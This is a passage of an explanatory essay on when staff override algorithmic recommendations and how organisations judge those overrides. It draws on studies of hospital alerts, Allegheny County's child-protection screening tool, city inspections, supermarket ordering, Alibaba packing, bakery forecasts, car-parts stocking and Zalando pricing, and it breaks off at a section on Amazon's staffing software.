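Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee invited clinicians to review its alerts in a programme called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme as an effort to improve safety and reduce burnout. Volunteers competed for points and prizes by proposing which alerts to remove and when others should appear or who should see them. According to VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022), work on 20% of the hospital's rule-based alerts cut interruptive alerts by 71,227 a week, or 15%. On those figures, staff still received about 400,000 a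 week. The figures do not measure whether staff paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

*Using shared clinical decision support* describes an academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found that 92% of the alerts were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which reduced alerts by 75% and improved acceptance.

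Hospitals can also keep an alert but make it less intrusive if the risk is small. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* evaluates a system with three levels of severity. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged and warnings stopped 54.2%. Reminders stopped only 1%, or 517 of 52,146.

These percentages reflect the force of each alert as much as doctors' judgement. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes two hospitals that used the same database of drug interactions. The hospital that sorted its alerts by severity had better compliance, but its most serious alerts blocked the order outright. These made up just 0.2% of the total, so the blocks took up little of doctors' time. Sorting alerts is safe only if the severity levels are right, because doctors will ignore nearly every alert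 in the lowest level.

### Sending the alert to someone else

Some alerts should go to a different person. The evidence for this is thinner, but one large teaching hospital tested a related idea by having pharmacists review alerts after doctors had overridden them. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. Pharmacists therefore reviewed about 40 overrides for each recommendation that doctors accepted, but doctors took their advice far more often than the software's.

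At its main hospital, Duke replaced the early warning score with one aimed mainly at charge nurses, who oversee the other nurses on a ward. The new version shows red, yellow or green and appears only around shift changes, at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Duke changed the underlying model at the same time, so even if results clearly improved, they would not show how much of the improvement came from changing who received the score.

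### Putting the order inside the alert

One clinician told Khan and Schnipper that the best alerts bring up the order for you. Other alerts flag a possible problem, but the doctor has to go back to an earlier screen to fix it.

*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* compared a redesigned alert recommending beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, with a commercial version. Clinicians did not immediately dismiss 66 of the 106 redesigned alerts (62%), against 17 of the 59 commercial ones (29%). They prescribed the drug after 15 of the redesigned alerts and none of the commercial ones, so most of the alerts they did not immediately dismiss still led to no prescription. The comparison tested the design as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

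The kidney alert came with its orders preselected, yet doctors who added them to the basket often left them unsigned. They signed 33–39% of the orders to start one of the two main types of drug, but only 12–14% of those to change the dose. They added the blood test to the basket after 28% of alerts and signed about a third of those orders, so roughly one alert in eleven led directly to a test.

Ready-made orders are also easy to sign by mistake. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seems to have mistakenly prescribed a drug from the alert. One patient noticed losartan on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that it might have been a misunderstanding and removed the drug from the chart.

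## Child-protection screening and city inspections: did overriding help?

To judge an overridden drug alert, a reviewer can check the patient's record for signs of harm. Child-protection decisions are harder to judge because when a call screener dismisses a report about a family, nobody visits the home, and the agency may never learn what a visit would have found.

Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have had a computer-generated risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. Researchers have studied the tool extensively, and a software fault that showed staff the wrong scores gave them an unusual chance to see whether staff would notice.

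### What the score predicts and what screeners decide

Screeners take calls from teachers, relatives and others who suspect abuse or neglect. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations, such as physical or sexual abuse. It can choose whether to investigate the rest, which make up roughly four-fifths of reports and include neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. A screener gathers the facts, runs the tool and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which sends a caseworker to investigate, or screen it out. A supervisor makes the final decision. The office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day.

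The tool searches county records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, criminal history and mental health treatment. It then estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years and gives the result as a score from 1 to 20, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and showed whichever of the two scores was higher. The county later dropped that prediction because people can report a family repeatedly for reasons other than serious abuse.

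Very high and very low scores come with a recommendation. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven, the software preselects screening out. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The caseworker who investigates never sees the score.

A two-year forecast may not show whether a child is in danger now, which is what the screener has to judge. Suppose a school reports a 15-year-old for missing classes. His family has a long history with the county, so his score is 19. That score may well be accurate, since courts often remove children from families with such records. But his absence from school is not evidence that he is in danger at home this week. Conversely, a toddler whose parents have just moved to the county could be the subject of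 a frightening allegation but have a low score because the county has almost no records on the family.

Removal is also an action the authorities take, and it measures harm to a child only indirectly. One screener remarked that the county's involvement was bound to increase the risk of removal, because only the county can remove children.

The county chose the two-year period because screeners already concentrate on immediate danger, and the designers wanted them to consider longer-term risk too. That is reasonable, since a mild allegation about a family with a troubling history may deserve a second look. But the screeners had to work out for themselves how to weigh the forecast against the allegation.

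### What screeners knew about the families

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine of the county's screeners and four supervisors. They found that staff decided whether to follow the score mainly based on details of the allegation that the tool could not use.

Some of these details made a high score less worrying. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. In one case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to result mainly from the inclusion of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Another parent had a criminal record but had stayed out of trouble for a decade. Staff could also judge a score too low. They screened in one low-scoring family because the caller had described worrying behaviour by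 a visiting relative, whom the tool had not counted.

Most of these overrides happened because the tool lacked relevant facts. It has included the type of allegation since 2018, but only in broad categories such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", and a screener cannot enter that a caller is probably retaliating against a former partner. Other overrides came from disagreement about the purpose of screening. Some staff thought long-term risk should play no part in it, and more data would not have changed their minds.

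Staff knew little about how the tool worked, partly because the county had withheld details for fear that they would manipulate the inputs. Some tested it by running the score with and without a particular relative to see how much it changed, and screeners bet informally on what a family would score. Their guesses were often right, but they wrongly believed that more children in a family meant a higher score. One participant avoided entering too many types of allegation if they might raise the score unfairly, a small workaround of the kind the county had feared.

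Scores in the middle of the range were the least useful, and screeners generally disregarded them because a 12 or a 13 gave no clear direction and came without an explanation. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they also ignored middle scores and paid attention to extremely high or low ones. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said that it relied too heavily on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed a decision to match it. The transcripts contained no evidence that they resisted algorithms on principle.

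### Pressure to agree

Screeners and supervisors in Allegheny believed they could override the tool only so often. An analytics team held monthly meetings on how often staff had overridden high-risk recommendations. Nobody knew of an official limit, but one supervisor said "someone's watching", and some staff admitted to agreeing with the score against their own judgement. Staff also had to explain each override of a high-risk recommendation in writing. The designers had hoped this would make people reflect and provide useful feedback, but staff found it tedious, and several said the replies merely explained why the score had been right.

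Kawakami and colleagues observed this pressure directly. One screener told them that the score had never changed her recommendation, but they then watched her switch from screening out to screening in after she saw a high score, even though it was below the level that triggered the mandatory rule. "I have to recommend it," she said. Her case is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on what staff say they do, and it means that some of the agreement in the county's records reflects obedience.

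Workload also gave staff a reason to screen reports out, since every report screened in gives a caseworker another family to investigate. One screener guessed that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool, and a supervisor screened out a family that scored 13 partly to spare colleagues the work. Although a supervisor can easily follow any single recommendation by clicking "screen in", the county can investigate only so many families, so accepting one more high-scoring report may mean having to dismiss another.

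### The fault that showed wrong scores

For at least part of the tool's first 17 months, some of the scores screeners saw were wrong. When the software looked up a family's history, it sometimes received a zero where the record showed, for example, several earlier reports. Neither the staff nor the county knew at the time.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Among families with the same displayed score, screeners who followed the tool blindly would investigate at the same rate whether the score was right or wrong. Screeners who used other information would investigate more often when the score was too low and less often when it was too high.

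The study covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate. Staff took the tool into account. They screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for a mandatory investigation before the tool was introduced, and 71% afterwards. The overall share of reports they screened in barely changed, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could.

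The screeners had not followed the tool blindly either. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Investigations then led to services for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. The investigators had not seen the scores, so their decisions are a partly independent check on the screeners.

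Staff were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. They screened in, and so investigated, 66% of all reports that carried a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged in error. Screening out a flagged report required a supervisor's approval, so staff were willing to go to some trouble to override a false flag.

Screeners managed this because they could still look up the correct records in the county's database, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that newer staff, who have always had a score, would necessarily do as well. They also suggest that showing staff the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged them from checking the original records.

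### A second look at the same fault

The fault depended partly on what was in families' records, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that screeners could see. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used a stricter method in a later paper with the same main title. They compared reports that had the same *correct* score, and adjusted for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener.

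When the displayed score was too low, the odds that staff screened the family in were about 70% higher than for a family whose score was correct. If staff had trusted the tool blindly, the odds would have been lower. The odds that an investigation led to services or to a reopened case were also nearly three times as high, so these families seem to have been at greater risk than the correct score indicated. Staff may therefore have been responding to serious allegations without noticing anything odd about the scores. The children would benefit equally either way, but this result doesn't show that screeners are good at detecting software faults.

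False mandatory flags look more troubling in the second paper than in the first. The first compared them with correct flags and found that staff accepted false flags less often. The second compared them with reports that had similar correct scores but no flag. A false flag appeared to make an investigation more likely, and those investigations appeared less likely to lead to services. But only 41 reports had a false flag, and neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The pattern would fit what staff told Kawakami and colleagues about the pressure to accept high-risk recommendations. Both papers' findings can be true, because staff can reject some false flags and still give in to others.

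The evidence from the fault suggests that staff were often right to investigate a family despite a low score, judging by what the investigators decided. The evidence is weaker on whether staff were right to screen out families despite a high score, because those families were not investigated.

### Racial disparities

Black children in Allegheny County are more likely than others to face an investigation, and critics feared that the tool would make this worse. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, screeners investigated 68% of reports involving a Black child before the county adopted the tool and 62% afterwards. For other reports, the figures were 59% and 53%, so the gap stayed at nine percentage points. If the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated the same number of families, the gap would have been 15 points.

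Overriding thus appears to have kept the gap between Black and white children from growing. For children of both races, staff considered factors besides the score, and those factors differed less between the groups than the scores did. Staff did not override more readily for one race than the other. Zhu and colleagues, who studied four years of the county's screening decisions and interviewed staff, likewise found a smaller gap than the algorithm alone would have produced.

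Other studies attribute the narrower gap to the tool itself. The county's review of research cites a 2023 analysis by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, in which the difference in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8, and the difference in removals after an investigation fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. The county has described this study as independent, but Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

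A Stanford team commissioned by the county reached a similar but less certain result. According to the county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared, but neither change was statistically significant. The gap in the share of investigated families who received services shrank by 92%, a statistically significant change.

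These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fogliato and colleagues studied the first version of the tool, up to the end of 2017, and found no change from before. The other two studies looked at a later version, from 2019 onwards, when the county had different rules for high and low scores. The Stanford team's later period also overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic.

Like Stevenson and Doleac in Virginia, the team used cases the tool did not cover as a comparison group. These were the reports of serious abuse that go straight to investigation. After the tool was introduced, the share of investigated families who received services fell by 20%. Among the serious abuse reports, it fell by 18%, so the tool probably explains little of the decline. Removals fell significantly only for families the tool had scored, which is more encouraging, but the county had changed other policies for those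 families at the same time.

The American Civil Liberties Union also analysed the tool. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, it found that the tool led staff to screen in Black families at a higher rate and gave higher scores to homes where somebody had a disability. A racial gap can shrink and still be large, and a smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions improved, since a county could also close it by investigating more white families who need no help.

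### Were children safer?

The best evidence on children's safety comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool at the child-protection agency in Larimer County, Colorado, which Grimon and Mills describe in *Better Together?* (2025). They measured harm with an index of suspected maltreatment built from hospital records. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not the agency investigated the family, so these records do not depend on the screener's decision the way removals do.

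Grimon and Mills conclude that an algorithm can improve decisions even when workers do not follow it by rote. According to Allegheny's review, the Colorado tool cut the gap between Black and white children in hospital admissions for injury by 56%. The trial compared decisions made with and without the tool. It did not compare workers who could override the tool with workers who had to follow it, so it supports giving staff a score but does not show how much freedom they should have to depart from it.

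Allegheny still uses its tool. In October 2026 the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, said that the tool supports screeners and supervisors and estimates the likelihood of "harm within two years". The county's 2024 review says more exactly that it predicts whether a court will remove the child. A screener who reads "harm" could easily mistake the score for a measure of danger.

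### Overrides by city inspectors

Inspectors decide where to go first, and a city can check some of these choices more easily because an inspection produces a list of violations. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, *Strategic Management Journal*, 2024) studied a pilot in a city inspections department. The department tried two algorithms, one much simpler than the other, to predict where violations were likely. Both predicted substantially better than the inspectors did, and even the simpler one would have helped.

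The department's decisions did not improve, because inspectors kept the authority to choose and often overrode the recommendations. They did so partly to pursue the department's other objectives, which is a respectable reason. An inspector might, for instance, prefer a business that is overdue for a visit to one with a higher predicted risk, much as Virginia's judges had aims besides preventing crime. But Kim, Glaeser and colleagues found that the overrides did not advance those other objectives enough to make up for the violations missed.

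This is a fairer test than counting missed violations alone, because it measures inspectors' decisions against their own stated aims as well as the algorithm's objective. It can still miss aims that nobody stated or measured. Unlike the Los Angeles housing caseworker, the inspectors could have acted on the recommendations, but they chose to visit other places. The researchers also interviewed 55 inspection departments. Some had tried using data to set priorities, and all left inspectors considerable authority over where to go.

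### Forecasts for Swiss job centres

Swiss employment offices tested software that helped caseworkers choose a programme, such as a training course, for each unemployed client. It predicted how the client would fare in the job market after each programme and suggested the best one. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) evaluated the software. Its advice was much closer to the caseworker's actual decision than a risk score is. A risk score identifies who is likely to stay unemployed, but a course may do more for someone at lower risk.

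The researchers randomly gave half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices access to the forecasts. All the caseworkers could still choose any programme, and those with access largely ignored the forecasts.

The trial therefore showed a lot about how far caseworkers followed the recommendations, but very little about whether the recommendations were good. If both groups of caseworkers send similar clients to similar programmes, their clients will find jobs at similar rates, even if the forecasts are excellent. The offices could have learned whether the recommended programmes were better only if caseworkers had followed at least a fair number of the recommendations.

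Behncke, Frölich and Lechner concluded that caseworkers need stronger incentives to comply with such systems. Incentives would make sense if caseworkers had ignored good advice out of habit, but they would be a poor remedy if the recommended courses were full or caseworkers knew that a client could not attend. If the forecasts were bad, incentives to comply would leave clients worse off.

### What it takes to judge an override

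It is hard to judge whether overriding helped, mainly because an agency sees only the outcome of the option somebody chose. Suppose a county flags 100 reports as high risk. Supervisors screen out 25 of them, and investigators find that 30 of the other 75 families, or 40%, need services. The supervisors chose well if only two of the 25 screened-out families needed services, but they dismissed the wrong families if 15 did. The county's records would look the same either way, because nobody visited those 25 families.

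Outcomes recorded for every family, such as hospital injuries, solve part of this problem. If a child whom the county screened out is later treated in hospital for a broken arm, the agency can find out. But it can't know whether an investigation would have prevented the injury. Similarly, when a child stays well after a visit, the agency can't tell whether the child would have been fine without it.

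Researchers deal with this by comparing groups. They can give the tool to randomly chosen staff, as in Colorado and Switzerland, to measure the combined effect of the tool and the overrides. To isolate the effect of the overrides, they can compare decision-makers who handle similar cases but override at different rates. For example, chance alone might decide which supervisor gets each report, and one supervisor might override 10% of the flags while another overrides 25%. If the two treat their other reports alike, a difference in injuries across their whole caseloads probably comes from the additional overrides.

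In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed methods for judging overrides of bail recommendations when the outcome is visible for only some defendants. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other judges, about one in ten, did no worse than the algorithm, so a court that banned all overrides could lose some useful ones.

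The method is harder to apply to Allegheny's hotline because, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out, screeners on different shifts receive different kinds of calls. A screener who works when schools are open may hear mostly from teachers. Researchers would have to compare colleagues on the same shift, or the county would have to distribute calls at random. The county could also send a caseworker to a random sample of the families whom supervisors had screened out against the tool's advice. This would show directly what the supervisors had missed, but it would intrude on some families who had done nothing wrong.

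Whether an override helped also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, argue that evaluations of risk tools in social work have used measures that do not match social workers' goals. If a county marks an override as a mistake whenever a court removes the child within two years, it judges the screener on how well she predicts removal, which is the algorithm's task. She may have been right that the child was safe that week, and the family's circumstances may have worsened a year later.

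An agency should keep the score exactly as the screener saw it, because researchers could not have studied the fault in Allegheny from corrected scores alone. It should also record what the screener knew and why she departed from the recommendation, listing a lack of caseworkers separately from doubt about the score. In 2024 Allegheny County said it planned to give screeners feedback on which of their own overrides improve decisions and which make them worse. To do this for families who were screened out, the county would first have to find out what happened to the children.

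## Shop ordering and parcel packing: using overrides to find what the software left out

Shops and warehouses can judge overrides more easily than a county deciding which families to visit, because they make similar decisions thousands of times and routinely count the stock, sales and labour that follow. A county cannot easily learn what would have happened to a family it decided not to visit. Shops and warehouses can also carry out some overrides and ignore others at random, which would be hard to justify when children are involved. Researchers have used these advantages to find out when overrides help, and sometimes to discover a cost that the software left out.

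### Supermarket managers who ordered early

Automated ordering systems typically set a reorder level for each product that covers the sales a shop expects before its next delivery, plus some spare stock in case demand is higher. When the goods on the shelf and in transit fall below that level, the software recommends an order large enough to restore it. Shops usually have to buy full cases, so a shop that needs five jars may have to buy twelve. Ordering no earlier than necessary keeps stock low, but many products can then reach their reorder levels at the same busy time of the week.

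*Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) examined how managers at five shops of a supermarket chain changed automated order recommendations, using data on 19,417 combinations of product and shop. Managers consistently brought orders forward from peak days to quieter ones. How far they did so depended on features of the product, including its case size relative to average demand, its shelf space and the uncertainty of its sales. The researchers concluded that managers were allowing for the cost of handling goods in the shop and the extra sales from keeping shelves full, both of which the software ignored.

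Handling costs can reverse the choice. Suppose a shop's regular staff can shelve 200 cases a day, each extra case costs €1 in overtime, and keeping a case in stock costs €0.05 a day. The software recommends 120 cases for Tuesday and 280 for Friday, and the manager moves 80 of Friday's cases to Tuesday, three days earlier.

| | Software's plan | Manager's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on Tuesday | 120 | 200 |
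| Cases on Friday | 280 | 200 |
| Cost of holding stock for longer | €0 | €12 |
| Overtime | €80 | €0 |
| Total | €80 | €12 |

A system that counts only the cost of stock would rate the manager's plan €12 worse, although the plan saves the shop €68 overall. But if the early cases did not fit on the shelves, staff would have to put them in the back room and fetch them later, at a cost of €1 each. The manager's plan would then cost €92, more than the software's. A sensible manager would therefore bring forward only products with room on the shelf.

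The manager could have followed the original recommendation only if staff were available to work overtime late on Friday. Otherwise, 80 cases would have stayed in the back room while the shelves were empty. Even with enough staff, the overtime would have made the recommendation more expensive to follow than the software calculated.

The researchers then wrote a procedure that adjusted the software's orders in the way managers tended to. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. In the 2010 journal version, they link the procedure to management coefficients theory, an older idea that experienced managers make good decisions on average but apply their own rules inconsistently. A formula based on their past decisions can outperform them by applying those rules consistently.

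This is good evidence that the managers had a reason for changing the orders, though it comes from only five shops. It is weaker evidence of how much money they saved, because the comparison with the new procedure covered workload and stock. Managers may also like a less busy Friday whether or not it saves money.

Uneven orders cause similar trouble at the distribution centre, where workers have to pick the goods. Ten Hagen (2022), in *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, used data from a large Dutch chain to calculate that bringing orders forward would cut the centre's capacity shortage by 50% without causing major problems in the shops. The reduction could reach 70% if shops kept more stock in their back rooms.

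### Larger boxes at Alibaba

At warehouses run by Cainiao, the logistics division of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software prescribes the box for each order and the sequence for packing the items, with the aim of leaving as little empty space as possible. A tight arrangement that works in the calculation can be hard to reproduce by hand, especially with many items or awkward shapes. A worker may find that the last item does not fit, then have to fetch a larger box and start again.

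Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that workers departed from the algorithm's instructions for about 5.8% of packages. Imdahl (2023), in the presentation *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, reports that roughly 75% of box changes were to a larger size and that packing time increased by 50%.

The researchers distinguish two reasons for these overrides. In an "information deviation", the worker has a better solution because she knows something the algorithm does not take into account, such as that a padded jacket will squash into a smaller box. In a "complexity deviation", she departs from the instructions because she dislikes them, cannot manage them or chooses not to follow them. This category combines advice that workers could not follow with advice they could have followed but rejected.

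The team did not try to separate the two. They used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box. For those "targeted" packages, a new version of the algorithm could prescribe a larger box from the start, while the original algorithm continued to handle the rest.

They tested the new version between 27 August and 9 September 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. They randomly assigned each order to the old or new algorithm. According to the published abstract, workers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of targeted packages under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one. Average packing time for targeted packages fell by 4.5%.

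The time saved is better evidence of improvement than the lower override rate, because it means workers completed the same kind of order faster. The lower override rate shows little by itself, since workers will override software less if it prescribes what they were going to do anyway, even if nobody packs any differently.

Fewer switches may account for only part of this saving. If a switch makes packing take 50% longer, reducing the switch rate from 29.5% to 23.8% should cut the average time by about 2.5%. Some of the rest may come from workers who would have followed the instruction to use the smaller box but struggled to fill it, and who found the larger one easier.

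Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. The company may spend more on boxes, but it saves more by avoiding delays. Larger boxes also take up more space in delivery vans, so a company considering this approach should include transport costs.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) lists the packing study among research showing that workers' discretion or resistance reduces the value of algorithmic advice. The switches at Alibaba did waste time, but the experiment recovered some of that time by changing the advice, without first persuading workers to trust it.

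### Bakers who departed from the forecast

Some of what staff know is harder to put into software than the size of a box. In *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and interviewed people there. They found that staff overruled the forecasts deliberately. Staff used local and sensory information that the system did not consider, and had aims that made little economic sense but were central to their craft.

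A chain could give the software some of the local information, such as the dates when a street market brings extra customers. But managers would have to decide whether they share the bakers' other aims before asking anyone to build them into a forecast.

Overrides can also look bad because an organisation measures the wrong thing. *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) covers more than 1.4 million decisions at a bakery business over 69 months. People soon relied on the AI forecasts, which reduced errors, while overriding the forecasts increased them. But the system was designed to reduce forecast error and therefore overproduction. Over the years, its forecasts drifted downwards and sales fell too.

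Sales records can hide this problem. If a shop bakes 80 rolls and sells out by three o'clock, it records 80 sales, even if 95 people wanted one. A forecast of 80 then looks perfect. A baker who makes 95 the next day may have a few left over, and her override will count as an error even though she turned away fewer customers. Forecast error alone therefore cannot show that the overrides in Fahse and Schmitt's study were bad for business, though their results do not show that the overrides helped either.

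### Merchants and new car parts

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha measured profit directly in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). They worked with an American car parts retailer whose software flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. The software's forecasts drew on local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations.

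The researchers randomly chose in which stores the retailer would carry out the buyers' overrides and in which it would ignore them. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that stores that carried out the overrides were 5.77% less profitable than those that followed the software.

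But the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% on products that were new to the market. They lowered it on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that buyers had information about new parts that the software lacked. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealership, which orders them from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore learn which parts are selling before independent retailers do. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers exchanged this kind of information all the time.

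Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. Software that relies on past sales may remove new products before they have had much time to sell, so buyers could do well just by keeping them longer. The retailer could test this by comparing the buyers' choices with a fixed rule that keeps every new product for a year. If the rule did equally well, the retailer would not need the buyers' inside information for this decision.

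### Learning from overrides

The supermarket and packing studies suggest a method for improving recommendations. The organisation records each recommendation and what staff did, then looks for features that predict an override, such as a busy delivery day or a package with many items. It asks staff what makes those cases different and looks for a cost, limit or fact that the software left out. After adding this, it compares the old and new versions side by side, preferably assigning cases at random.

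The test should measure an outcome such as packing time or profit, not just how often staff and software agree. Otherwise the organisation may mistake software that has only learned to imitate its staff for an improvement. An organisation can also leave the software unchanged and enforce compliance, as Amazon has with its staffing software, but it then risks making staff follow recommendations that ignore whatever the software left out.

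The reasons staff override recommendations matter even when a prediction works well. A supermarket that knows shelving labour is the problem can add the number of staff on duty to the calculation, so the recommendations will change if it hires a night crew. A model that has only learned that managers order early may keep recommending early orders when nobody needs them. The larger boxes at Alibaba saved time, but if confusion was the main difficulty, a simpler packing diagram might have saved some of the same time with less cardboard.

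An organisation also has to repeat the analysis, because staff change how they adjust recommendations as the software changes. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that planners make smaller adjustments as algorithms improve. A model based on last year's overrides could therefore correct a fault that no longer exists. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a language model that adapts the orders proposed by a mathematical formula. As a similar precaution, the model's instructions require it to record only lasting changes supported by evidence, and to delete any that are no longer true.

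When an organisation cannot easily record what its staff know, it can try to identify the decisions they are likely to help with. At the car-parts retailer, buyers could choose which products to stock while the software distributed them among stores. Imdahl describes a different arrangement, in which a model predicts which orders a planner would improve and automates the rest. It automated more than 70% of orders. Planners changed 5.9% of the orders they still reviewed, and 47% of those changes were improvements, so even with this selection, many changes did not help.

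### Habits and private interests

Overrides can be predictable without revealing anything the software should have considered. Managers in a field experiment described in Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab's *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) also changed the timing of automated orders, postponing some that the system recommended and rushing to place others that it did not. The study attributes this to behavioural biases. Some of these early orders might look just like those placed by the supermarket managers the Dutch researchers studied. To tell useful overrides from bad habits, a retailer would have to check whether the early orders moved work to quiet days and how they affected costs.

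Managers may also correct for something the software has already included. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, from Kühne Logistics University in Germany, describes a study of 30 million forecasts for a large European grocery retailer. Planners adjusted about 5% of them, and only half of the adjustments improved the result. The planners tended to overcompensate for the weather or a discount that was already part of the forecast. Adding another allowance for discounts would make this worse. Showing planners what the forecast already includes might help more.

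The most detailed evidence on sorting good overrides from bad ones comes from pricing at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, but category managers can override these discounts. The managers know a lot about fashion trends that the data may not capture. They also always choose the same discount in every country, even though demand differs, which saves them a lot of work because an average category contains about 39,000 products.

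Zalando's managers set the same price everywhere because they are short of time. If Zalando treated this uniform pricing as a constraint and built it into the algorithm, it would lose one of the main advantages of automation.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, instead used the company's forecasts to predict how each override would affect the profit margin. Their first experiment covered the half of overrides with the worst predicted effects, on 32,897 products in 12 countries. They blocked some of these at random for 15 days, without the managers' knowledge. Blocking the overrides raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237% on the researchers' measure.

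A second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the overrides with above-average predictions reduced profit. As with the bail judges, a complete ban would therefore have lost some useful decisions.

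Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut prices because they expect to have too much stock, and clothes that do not sell this month may fetch much less at the end of the season. Some overrides that reduced profit during the experiment could have prevented larger losses later. Three of the four researchers also worked for Zalando, although they assigned the products at random.

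Private interests are harder to deal with because the person may be overriding the model knowingly. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes research by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole at a car-parts retailer that supplies both its own stores and independently owned ones. Managers overrode the stocking model about 48% of the time. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode it when they probably should not have. As in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment, they did better where the model had little historical data.

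Managers were no more likely to override recommendations for independent stores than for company stores, but they reduced the recommended stock in 37% of overrides for independent stores, compared with 7% for company stores. Independent owners seemed more concerned about cash, and managers said the owners saw the model as a ploy to sell them more parts. Managers tended to give in, and the stores often went without parts that would probably have sold.

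A model trained on these overrides would learn that independent stores need fewer parts, which would suit the owners but reduce the retailer's sales. The owners' reluctance may still reflect a real constraint, since they have to pay for parts that might sit on a shelf for months. The researchers suggest selling on consignment, so that owners pay for a part only after a customer buys it. If owners still refused the parts, a cash shortage would be a less convincing explanation.

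## Amazon's staffing software: answering overrides with enforcement

Zalando blocked some of its managers' discounts for about two weeks to find out which were worthwhile, while Amazon has considered a more permanent restriction on its managers. In June and July 2026, Business Insider reported on software that Amazon was testing to decide where warehouse staff should work. According to internal documents and messages the publication had seen, some managers were avoiding the software's recommendations, and Amazon planned to limit how far managers could depart from them.

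### How the software moves workers

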